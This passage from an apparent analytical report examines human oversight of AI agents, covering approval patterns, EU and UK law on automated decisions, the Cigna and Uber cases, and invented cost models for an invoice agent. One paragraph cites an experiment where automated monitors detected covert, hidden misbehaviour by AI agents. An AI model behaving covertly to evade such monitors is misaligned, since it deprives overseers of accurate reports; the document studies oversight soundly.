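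Retraining after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. If people lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to help, they need to start about 37% above the required level (1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37). Until the retraining takes effect, the organisation could tell reviewers to reject more readily. In the model, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% raises detection at the start of the failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, but it also leaves four times as many wrongly rejected cases to sort out.

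Some work can stop while a failed check is repaired. The invoice company could hold payments for a day, so it needs a much smaller reserve of skilled reviewers than a hospital does. But it has to know that the check has failed, and Bainbridge raised the same problem earlier by asking who notices when an alarm system stops working properly. Sending planted errors to both the automated reviewer and the human reviewers would show whether either was getting worse.

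#### Evidence that would divide the two sides

A useful trial would randomly assign teams to ordinary approval prompts, automated limits, or approvals redesigned along the lines Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and run for at least six months. Researchers would plant the same errors in all three groups. Some should be errors that no rule anticipates, or actions that go beyond what the user meant to allow, where auto mode has done badly in independent tests.

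The most informative result would be the share of the automated reviewer's misses that people catch. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% with ordinary prompts. If reviewers with better screens, regular breaks and time to refuse caught half, and still did after six months, there would be a good case for repairing human review. If they also ended up near 5%, the money would be better spent on automated limits. The trial should then switch off the automated reviewer for a day and test everyone unaided. Gan and Gan propose a long-term study of unaided performance that would link records of people's practice to repeated tests of how well they detect errors.

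## What the law requires of the human step

Even if such a trial favoured automated limits, a company could not always drop human review, because the law restricts how far it can leave some decisions to software. In Europe, two kinds of law matter most, and a company can comply with one and still break the other. The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to oversee certain AI systems. Data protection law, which already applies, depends on whether a person took a real part in each decision about an individual.

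Neither has much effect on the invoice agent, since paying companies for goods is not a high-risk use under the AI Act and rarely seriously affects an individual. Both apply to an agent that screens job applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply to one employer. The agent scores every application, then proposes 100 people for interview and 900 for rejection.

### The EU AI Act

The Act's main oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The rest are listed by use in Annex III, which includes analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025), as well as uses in areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and border control. A listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, as an agent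 that scores applicants does.

Article 14 tells providers, the companies that develop these systems, how to design them. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output in any particular case;
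- interrupt it, for example with a stop button, so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve every case. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so some systems might need an approval step, but for others a supervisor with good information and a working stop button could be enough.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of them to be the person operating the system. The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

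The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. The employer in the example would have to tell applicants that it uses such a system.

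Deployers can organise their own staff, but they must follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions for the screening agent require a recruiter to confirm every rejection, the employer can't let the agent reject anyone without that confirmation, even though the Act contains no such rule.

#### When the duties start

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

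Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using a screening agent from 2027 without these duties. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, so the exemption may depend on whether that counts as a significant change.

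One duty already applies, and it also covers the invoice agent. Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

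In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber told Reuters its policies include human reviews. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment yet, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

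#### When a score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited companies' ability to argue that their software only advises and that someone else decides. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

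The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get the score explained, because the lender did not calculate it and the agency would have no duty to explain the lender's decision.

The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could extend to hiring. If employers nearly always follow the scores from a vendor's screening agent, the vendor may be making the decisions under Article 22, even though a recruiter at each employer gives the final approval.

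#### The UK's test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this part. Since 5 February 2026, companies have been able to make most significant decisions automatically, though decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, remain restricted. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists the safeguards companies must provide: the rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. A company that adds a recruiter may therefore owe applicants fewer specific rights than one that leaves the decision to software. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

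Much therefore depends on what "meaningful" means. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains its view in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant information, have the authority to change the result, and complete the review before the company applies the decision. These conditions apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system doesn't count as taking part in its decisions.

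Most employers the ICO spoke to thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools were making them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who sees each applicant's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one.

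The guidance was still a draft in August 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). The ICO must also write a code of practice that courts will have to take into account. In October it began collecting evidence on AI agents (Heaton, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, 2026). Its director of technology regulation said that agents' autonomy was no excuse for breaking the rules.

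### Singapore's guidance for agents

The European rules apply to AI systems or automated decisions in general. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is voluntary and does not replace existing law.

The framework recommends limiting an agent's tools and access before deployment, then choosing when a person must approve an action. Suitable points include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments or permanent deletions, and behaviour unusual for the agent. The framework also warns about automation bias and recommends training reviewers and regularly checking that their oversight works.

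Under this approach, the screening agent could read and summarise applications on its own but would need approval before sending a rejection. It might also have to stop if it suddenly began rejecting far more people than usual.

### The screening agent under each pattern

All four patterns could satisfy Article 14 if the people in charge can understand, override and stop the agent. They differ much more under data protection law, as the ICO interprets it.

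| Pattern | How the employer uses the agent | Is a person meaningfully involved in the rejections? |
|---|---|---|
| Review-and-approve | A recruiter considers all 1,000 applications and makes each decision | Yes, unless the recruiter clears low scores in bulk |
| Exception handling | The agent rejects the 700 lowest scorers, and a recruiter decides the other 300 | Only among the 300 |
| Parallel work: separate judgements | The recruiter and the agent each assess every applicant, and the recruiter settles differences before anyone hears back | Yes, if the recruiter's judgement can change the result |
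| Parallel work: review without stopping | The agent sends rejections, and the recruiter checks them afterwards | No, because the check comes too late |
| Supervisory control | The recruiter sets the criteria, watches the totals and can pause the agent | No |

The arrangement can still be legal if the answer is no. A British employer could use it with the required safeguards. An employer in the EU would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, most likely that automation is necessary for entering into a contract. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to produce a shortlist. That argument is much weaker for 1,000 applications, which a recruiter could read in 50 hours at three minutes each.

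The employer could save some of that time with fixed rules. The ICO distinguishes between software that evaluates a person and software that applies a simple rule someone has already set. If a driving job legally requires a licence, rejecting applicants who lack one may not count as a decision by the system, but rejecting applicants the agent rates as a poor "fit" would.

Alternatively, the agent could pass strong applicants to interview and the recruiter could read only the proposed rejections. This protects the people most likely to lose out, but it falls short of the meaningful human involvement that the ICO expects for every candidate. If there are only 100 interview places, each automatic pass also leaves one fewer for an applicant the recruiter might have preferred.

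### 1.2 seconds per signature

A dispute over the American health insurer Cigna shows how little a required signature can involve. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described Cigna's PxDx system in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The software checked whether Cigna would pay for each treatment given the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

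At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, and a recruiter could clear the 900 proposed rejections in 18 minutes. The rate is an average over batches, so it doesn't mean a doctor looked at each claim for about a second. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was not AI but a simple way of matching codes, which it used on common, low-cost procedures to pay doctors faster. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care, and that patients could appeal. But a patient whose claim Cigna wrongly denied might still have to pay the bill.

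Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it rejected insurance claims without the individual examination that state law requires, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In March 2025, the judge dismissed their legal claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, but let the case continue, Bloomberg Government reports in *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The allegations remain unproven, because in August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence and had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

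### Who takes the blame

If an agent rejects a qualified applicant for a bad reason, the employer could blame the recruiter who approved the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame and protect the system, despite having little control over it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators received much of the blame although a light on their control panel had led them to believe an open valve was closed.

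The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona partly fits this description. An Uber test car failed to brake for her while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had some responsibility, but Uber had designed a job that required someone to watch a mostly reliable car for hours.

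So far, legal responsibility in the office cases has fallen mainly on companies. The AI Act imposes its duties on providers and deployers, the Dutch authority fined Uber and not its managers, and the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Cigna names companies as defendants, not doctors. A reviewer can still lose their job, so Elish's argument applies less to who pays a fine than to what happens inside the company afterwards. If the company dismisses the recruiter but keeps the same agent and workload, the next recruiter is likely to make the same mistake.

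### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes a broader criticism, based on 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made without a person, others require that officials can overrule the algorithm, and others ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the protection these policies expect, and the low catch rates in experiments with agents support this view. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. An agency that could not justify letting software decide alone can adopt the same software with an official overseeing it, then blame the official when the software fails.

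Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan. If no reviewer could make the system safe enough, the agency should not use it.

Defenders of human oversight reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify others, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity and slowing a process down. A rejected applicant may value an explanation from someone who can reconsider, even if that person misses as many errors as the software does. But these reasons justify a different job from the one most approval steps create. A recruiter who clears 900 rejections in bulk gives no reasons and never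 speaks to an applicant. Crootof and colleagues accept that lawmakers need to specify the person's purpose.

Another reply is that oversight often fails because the overseer lacks something that a company could provide. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. If the allegations are true, Cigna's doctors had the power to refuse a denial but had not read the files that would have given them a reason to. More time and information might have helped, but would also have made each denial far more expensive, which may be why a company would choose the faster process.

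Green and these defenders agree that a person's presence proves little by itself, so it matters how regulators test human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments. With a checklist, regulators could confirm that the recruiter has had training and can override the agent. In an experiment, they could hide 50 strong applications among the agent's proposed rejections and count how many the recruiter saves from rejection. Only the experiment would provide the kind of evidence Green wants before an organisation adopts the system, but Article 14 does not specify how many of the 50 the recruiter would have to find.

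## Choosing and combining the patterns: one workload costed four ways

Where the law leaves the choice open, a company can compare the patterns by cost. In the invoice example, 20 of the 1,000 daily invoices are wrong, each uncaught error costs $400, and a three-minute review costs $2 at $40 an hour. These figures and those added below are invented, but a company can follow the same steps with its own.

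### Errors scattered among good invoices

With no review, the company loses 20 × $400 = $8,000 a day.

Under review-and-approve, 1,000 reviews cost $2,000. If the clerks catch 90% of the errors, two get through and cost $800, for a total of $2,800. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, about 17 errors get through and cost $6,912. That brings the total to $8,912, so the company would save money by not reviewing.

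Suppose that under exception handling the agent flags 100 invoices, which cost $200 to review. If flag recall is 80%, those 100 include 16 of the 20 errors, and a clerk who catches 90% stops 14.4 of them. The other 5.6 errors cost $2,240, bringing the total to $2,440. Reviewing the remaining 900 invoices would cost another $1,800 but save $1,440, because they contain only four errors.

That advantage depends on flag recall. At 75% recall, exception handling costs $2,800, the same as full review with a 90% catch rate, and below 75% it costs more. But a 90% catch rate is optimistic for full review, because errors are much rarer among all invoices than among flagged ones. If full review catches only 60% of errors, it costs $5,200, and exception handling is cheaper when flag recall is above about 42%.

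Duplicate work, the form of parallel work that checks every invoice, takes much more labour. If a clerk needs eight minutes to process an invoice from the original documents, 1,000 invoices cost about $5,333 before anyone settles a disagreement. If the agent and the clerk make mistakes independently, having a second clerk settle the 68 disagreements counted earlier adds $453. One error that both made still gets through, bringing the total to $6,187. If the second clerk settles one disagreement in ten wrongly, the total rises to $8,907, which is more than the cost of no review.

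| Arrangement | Staff cost | Errors that get through | Loss from errors | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 20 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Full review, 90% catch rate | $2,000 | 2 | $800 | $2,800 |
| Full review, 13.6% catch rate | $2,000 | 17.3 | $6,912 | $8,912 |
| Exception handling | $200 | 5.6 | $2,240 | $2,440 |
| Duplicate work, every disagreement settled correctly | $5,787 | 1 | $400 | $6,187 |
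| Duplicate work, one disagreement in ten settled wrongly | $5,787 | 7.8 | $3,120 | $8,907 |

Duplicating a few invoices can still make sense. Each one costs about $3.79 more than a review. Even if the second clerk settles every disagreement correctly, duplication stops 95% of the agent's errors, compared with 90% for review. The extra money is therefore worth spending only when an error would cost more than about $3,800. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, that threshold falls to about $540. A company might also duplicate 50 random invoices a day, for about $290, to find out how many errors its rules and reviewers miss.

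### A fault that affects every invoice

A different kind of fault can also make every invoice wrong on one working day in 50, perhaps because a faulty update has put the wrong bank details into the company's supplier records. If nobody stops the agent that day, the company loses $400,000. Over 50 days, that averages $8,000 a day, the same as the scattered errors.

A supervisor who stops the agent one hour into an eight-hour day limits the damage to 125 payments, or $50,000. This cuts the average loss by $7,000 a day, to $1,000. A full-time supervisor at $40 an hour costs $320 a day. The job would pay for itself even if such a fault occurred only once in four years.

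The same supervisor would do almost nothing about the 20 scattered errors. They happen every day, so today's totals look like yesterday's, and nobody watching a dashboard will notice one duplicate payment of $380. The clerks would miss the faulty supplier record. When they compare an invoice with it, the account numbers match, because the agent took its number from the same record. On the dashboard, however, payments to accounts the company has never used before jump from a handful a day to 125 an hour. Case review therefore finds errors that are visible within one case but misses those that are visible only across many, which supervision finds.

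The division isn't absolute. If the update had made the agent misread amounts, a clerk would see one wrong invoice after another and could report the problem within minutes. But someone has to combine the seven clerks' reports, because each clerk might mistake a run of rejections for an ordinary bad batch.

A single mistake can also grow into a systematic fault when agents share information. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from IT support. One agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen account and records that conclusion in shared memory. Other agents read it and lock accounts and isolate devices, and staff receive thousands of tickets that each look plausible on their own.

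Telukunta and colleagues propose measuring this danger by the average number of further errors that each error triggers. If the average is 0.5, one error leads to a total of about two, including the original (1 ÷ (1 − 0.5)). At 0.9 the total is about ten, and at 1 or more the expected total has no limit. They recommend keeping the average below 1 under the heaviest load, for example by separating groups of agents so an error in one group cannot reach the others.

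### When the ranking changes

For scattered errors, the choice between no review, exception handling and full review depends mainly on the day's potential loss, which is the number of errors times the cost of each. The table keeps the catch rate at 90%, flag recall at 80% and the share of flagged invoices at 10%.

| Change to the example | No review | Full review | Exception handling | Cheapest |
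|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8,000 | $2,800 | $2,440 | Exceptions |
| Error rate of 0.05% | $200 | $2,020 | $256 | No review |
| Error rate of 5% | $20,000 | $4,000 | $5,800 | Full review |
| Each error costs $4,000 | $80,000 | $10,000 | $22,600 | Full review |
| The company recovers $300 of every $400 | $2,000 | $2,200 | $760 | Exceptions |

Skipping review is cheapest when the potential loss is below about $280 a day, exception handling is cheapest from there to $10,000, and full review is cheapest above $10,000. The original example, at $8,000, is close to the upper limit. If each error cost $500 instead of $400, exception handling and full review would cost the same. A company with figures like these should measure its own flag recall and catch rate before it relies on the ranking.

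Losses usually vary from invoice to invoice, so the company can give more protection to invoices where an error would cost more. For an ordinary invoice, a second reviewer who catches 90% of what the first one missed saves only $0.72 for $2 of work. If an error would cost $20,000, the same second review saves $36. Both figures assume that the two reviewers miss different errors.

Being able to reverse an error lowers its cost only if someone finds the error in time. In the table's last row, full review before payment costs more than no review. But the company recovers the $300 only if a supplier reports the overpayment or someone checks the accounts, so cheap reversal is a reason to move checks to after payment, not to drop them.

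Higher volume does not change the ranking if the number of clerks grows with it, but companies often add work faster than staff. Suppose the agent's load doubles to 2,000 invoices, with 40 errors, and the clerks have to review them all in the same 50 hours, or 90 seconds per invoice. If their catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, full review costs $8,400. Exception handling costs $4,880, including a second clerk, because one could not keep up with 200 flagged invoices a day.

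A supervisor costs $320 however few invoices there are, so supervision is harder to justify at low volume. With the fault that occurs one day in 50, a dedicated supervisor costs more than they save below about 46 invoices a day. A small firm would do better with an automatic spending limit and someone who can respond to an alert between other jobs.

### A combined design

Because scattered errors and systematic faults need different checks, a company can combine the patterns. For the invoice agent, that could mean:

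- **Approval for irreversible acts.** The agent cannot change bank details, pay a new account or send a payment above a set amount until a person approves, however confident it is.
- **Exceptions for the rest.** A clerk reviews other invoices that break a rule or receive a low confidence score. Together with the approvals, these make up the 100 flagged invoices.
- **A random sample.** A clerk checks 45 of the other 900 invoices before payment.
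- **A supervisor who can stop everything.** One person watches totals and alerts, and can pause one kind of payment or all of them.

The next table combines the losses from the scattered errors and the systematic fault. It assumes that no one who looks at invoices one at a time would notice the fault. It slightly overstates the losses because it also counts the usual 20 errors on the day when everything is wrong.

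| Arrangement | Staff cost | Scattered errors | Systematic fault | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Full review, 90% catch rate | $2,000 | $800 | $8,000 | $10,800 |
| Exception handling | $200 | $2,240 | $8,000 | $10,440 |
| Supervision | $320 | $8,000 | $1,000 | $9,320 |
| Combined design | $610 | $2,168 | $1,000 | $3,778 |

The random sample costs $90 a day and saves about $72 by catching errors, so the company pays about $18 a day to learn how many errors its exception rules miss. The largest remaining cost is the scattered errors that nobody flags, and better exception rules would reduce it more than extra clerks would. An automatic pause like the one costed earlier, which limited the cost of a fault to about $5,800, would also cut the average cost of systematic faults from $1,000 a day to about $117.

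Several sources recommend a similar combination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises companies to review overall performance, monitor the system as it runs, and require individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. Telukunta and colleagues would reserve approval for actions with serious consequences, and would test the stop switches every quarter and record how long they take.

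*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that automated monitors inspect everything and people judge selected cases. It cites a 2025 experiment in which this approach raised detection of hidden misbehaviour by about 15% compared with having people oversee everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiment used a test environment built for covert misbehaviour, so the size of the gain may not carry over to payments or ordinary software.

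The same work warns that an approval step with no exception can become unsafe when delay does more harm than the action. If the only approver is ill, the company might miss an electricity payment and lose power. The company can name a deputy in advance and let a senior manager release urgent payments, with a review the next day. Each emergency release needs a record so that the company can tell if people are using the emergency procedure routinely, such as every week.

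### Dividing a fixed amount of attention

The combined design does not specify how a person should divide limited time between checking individual steps and watching the whole process. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) models this choice mathematically for AI-assisted research, where one agent handles each stage of a study.

At each stage, the agent produces several candidate results and keeps the best. The researcher spends a share s of their oversight time on a check at that stage and the remaining 1 − s on general oversight. General oversight improves the whole result. The check reduces the burden of fitting the agent's output into the rest of the study, which grows with the number of candidates. In symbols, quality is proportional to

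exp[Z × (1 − s)] × exp[−c × n × exp(−A × s)].

Z is the productivity of general oversight and A the productivity of the check. The number of candidates is n, and c is higher when the candidates are more alike in quality. Moving a little more time to the check gives up Z and gains c × n × A × exp(−A × s), which shrinks as s grows. The best share is where the two are equal:

s = (1 ÷ A) × ln(c × n × A ÷ Z).

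Suppose A is 4, Z is 2, c is 2 and the agent produces five candidates. The researcher should then spend ln(20) ÷ 4, or about 75%, of their time on the check. With one candidate, the share falls to about 35%. If general oversight is also four times as productive, so that Z is 8, the share falls to zero. Whenever c × n × A is no larger than Z, the best choice is to have no approval step at that stage and spend all the time on general oversight.

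The formula is hard to apply to a payment system. It contains neither an error rate nor the cost of an error, which largely decide the ranking for invoices. In the model, the agent's familiarity with the task affects how much the checks help but not the best share. Nobody has an established way to measure A or Z in an office, and Zhu and colleagues chose simple forms for the equations. The formula is more useful as a reminder that approvals take time away from something else.

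#### What the experiment tested

Zhu and colleagues also ran 280 AI-assisted studies using four sets of health and population data. In the main comparison, the AI wrote its own analysis code and proceeded without human decisions in 100 runs. Another 100 runs used fixed code for data and calculations, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and publication. Expert graders found critical failures in 72% of the first group and 16% of the second.

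That difference combines the effects of fixed code and human approval. A further 80 runs separated them, with 20 runs in each group.

| Share of runs with a critical failure | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and calculations | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

With fixed code in place, adding approval reduced the number of failed runs from seven to four, which could easily be due to chance. Fixed code seems to have helped at least as much as approval. For the invoice company, this suggests letting ordinary software calculate totals and look up account numbers before adding more people to check them.

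The scoring also favoured the runs with approval. Zhu and colleagues counted a person's refusal to publish a flawed study as a success, but the unrestricted system had no opportunity to refuse. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad studies from being published, but a person who rejected everything would have had no failures. The experiment switched the approval steps on or off and never varied how people divided their time, so it did not test the formula for the best share.

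### When to loosen or tighten control

A company should loosen control one type of case at a time, based on evidence from live work, because tests before release are not enough. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations ran such tests, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass them and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

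Suppose the company checks 300 randomly chosen invoices from familiar suppliers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At 45 checks a day, checking 300 invoices takes seven working days.

This works only if the checks find every error. If the clerk catches 60% of errors, the same clean record shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. If the clerk catches 13.6%, it shows only that the rate is below about 7%. The checkers need more time and better evidence than ordinary reviewers, or the company can duplicate the work for this sample.

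Whether a 1% error rate is low enough depends on how much each error costs. If a review costs $2 and catches 90% of errors, routine review at that rate costs more than it saves when an error costs less than about $222. If an error costs $400, the company would need the longer clean record described earlier, about 540 invoices, before dropping routine review. No clean record justifies releasing a payment without review if it could ruin the company, or removing a person where the law requires one.

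The company also has to decide in advance how many attempts the agent gets. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 invoices. If the company starts a new test after every failure, the agent will eventually pass by luck.

The company has to restart the count when it changes models, because the old record describes a different system. New instructions, tools or document formats can matter just as much. If the company replaced its model every month and needed seven working days of checks each time, it would spend about a third of its working time under tighter control. It could avoid this by running the new model in shadow mode while the old one keeps making payments.

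The company should tighten control faster than it loosens it. A single payment to a fraudulent account may justify requiring approval for that kind of payment the same day. For ordinary errors, the company can rely on its monthly random sample of about 900 unflagged invoices, in which it expects to find four errors. If the error rate had not changed, nine or more would turn up in only about one month in fifty, so nine errors would justify wider exception rules or a return to full review until someone finds the cause.

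#### An error budget

Telukunta and colleagues propose a continuous version of this rule, adapted from the way engineers manage the reliability of large websites. The company sets a target for correct decisions, and the permitted number of errors becomes a budget:

error budget = (1 − target) × number of decisions.

A target of 99.4% accuracy for outgoing invoices allows 120 errors in 20 working days. The agent may do more alone while the error count is well below that limit. As the count rises, the company sends more work to people, and once it reaches 120, the company stops expanding what the agent may do alone. The combined design would let through about 108 errors a month, leaving little room to spare.

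A silent error uses up none of the budget until someone finds it, so a company that counted only complaints would give the most freedom to the agent whose mistakes were hardest to see. The company should instead estimate the total number of errors from the random sample, where each error found in a 5% sample represents about 20. The empirical studies in *The CASE Framework* classify public incidents, tools and deployments, so they do not show whether such a budget reduces losses.

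### What companies report doing

Many large companies keep a person in the process but do not review every action. KPMG's release *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) reports that 63% of organisations required human validation of agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier. KPMG surveyed 237 leaders of American organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue.

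In the slides for the same survey, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026), 57% of respondents gave a narrower answer about managing risk over the next 6 to 12 months, in which a person validates outputs "but does not oversee each agentic action or decision". The figure was 52% by June, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2 2026* (2026), but each survey had about 200 respondents, so the fall could be due to chance. None of these answers shows whether the output waits for the person, so they could describe either approval before the finished work takes effect or a check afterwards.

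In September 2026, KPMG found that 49% of companies had defined high-risk situations in which agents may not decide alone, and 70% used real-time dashboards to monitor performance. The combined design includes both practices, but the published figures do not show how many companies had both.

Other surveys seem to find much more independence. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. For each of five kinds of AI, from chatbots to process automation, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. But HFS Research's *Market Impact Report* (2026) found that only 7% of 505 executives' companies used AI with high autonomy in critical work. Both findings can be true, since a company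 may let software sort emails unattended and still require approval for payments.

Views on autonomy may also be changing quickly. Plumb reports that among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that allowed some unreviewed changes to live systems, or were working towards it, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. But the August survey had only 140 self-selected respondents, and July's respondents were a different group.

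An organisation can have a rule for human intervention without its staff knowing how to use it. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,145 leaders in 20 countries and territories. Only about 35% said their organisation was very clear about where people should review or override AI, and about the same share said it was very clear about how easily staff could pause AI.

Companies seem even less prepared for a systematic fault. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) covers 950 senior business leaders. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that 95% of the organisations in that survey did not let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review, but only one in five had tested a plan for responding to AI failures. In the invoice example, the $1,000 average assumes that the supervisor stops the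 agent within an hour, and each further hour adds another $1,000 a day. A company that has never practised stopping its agents does not know which figure applies to it.
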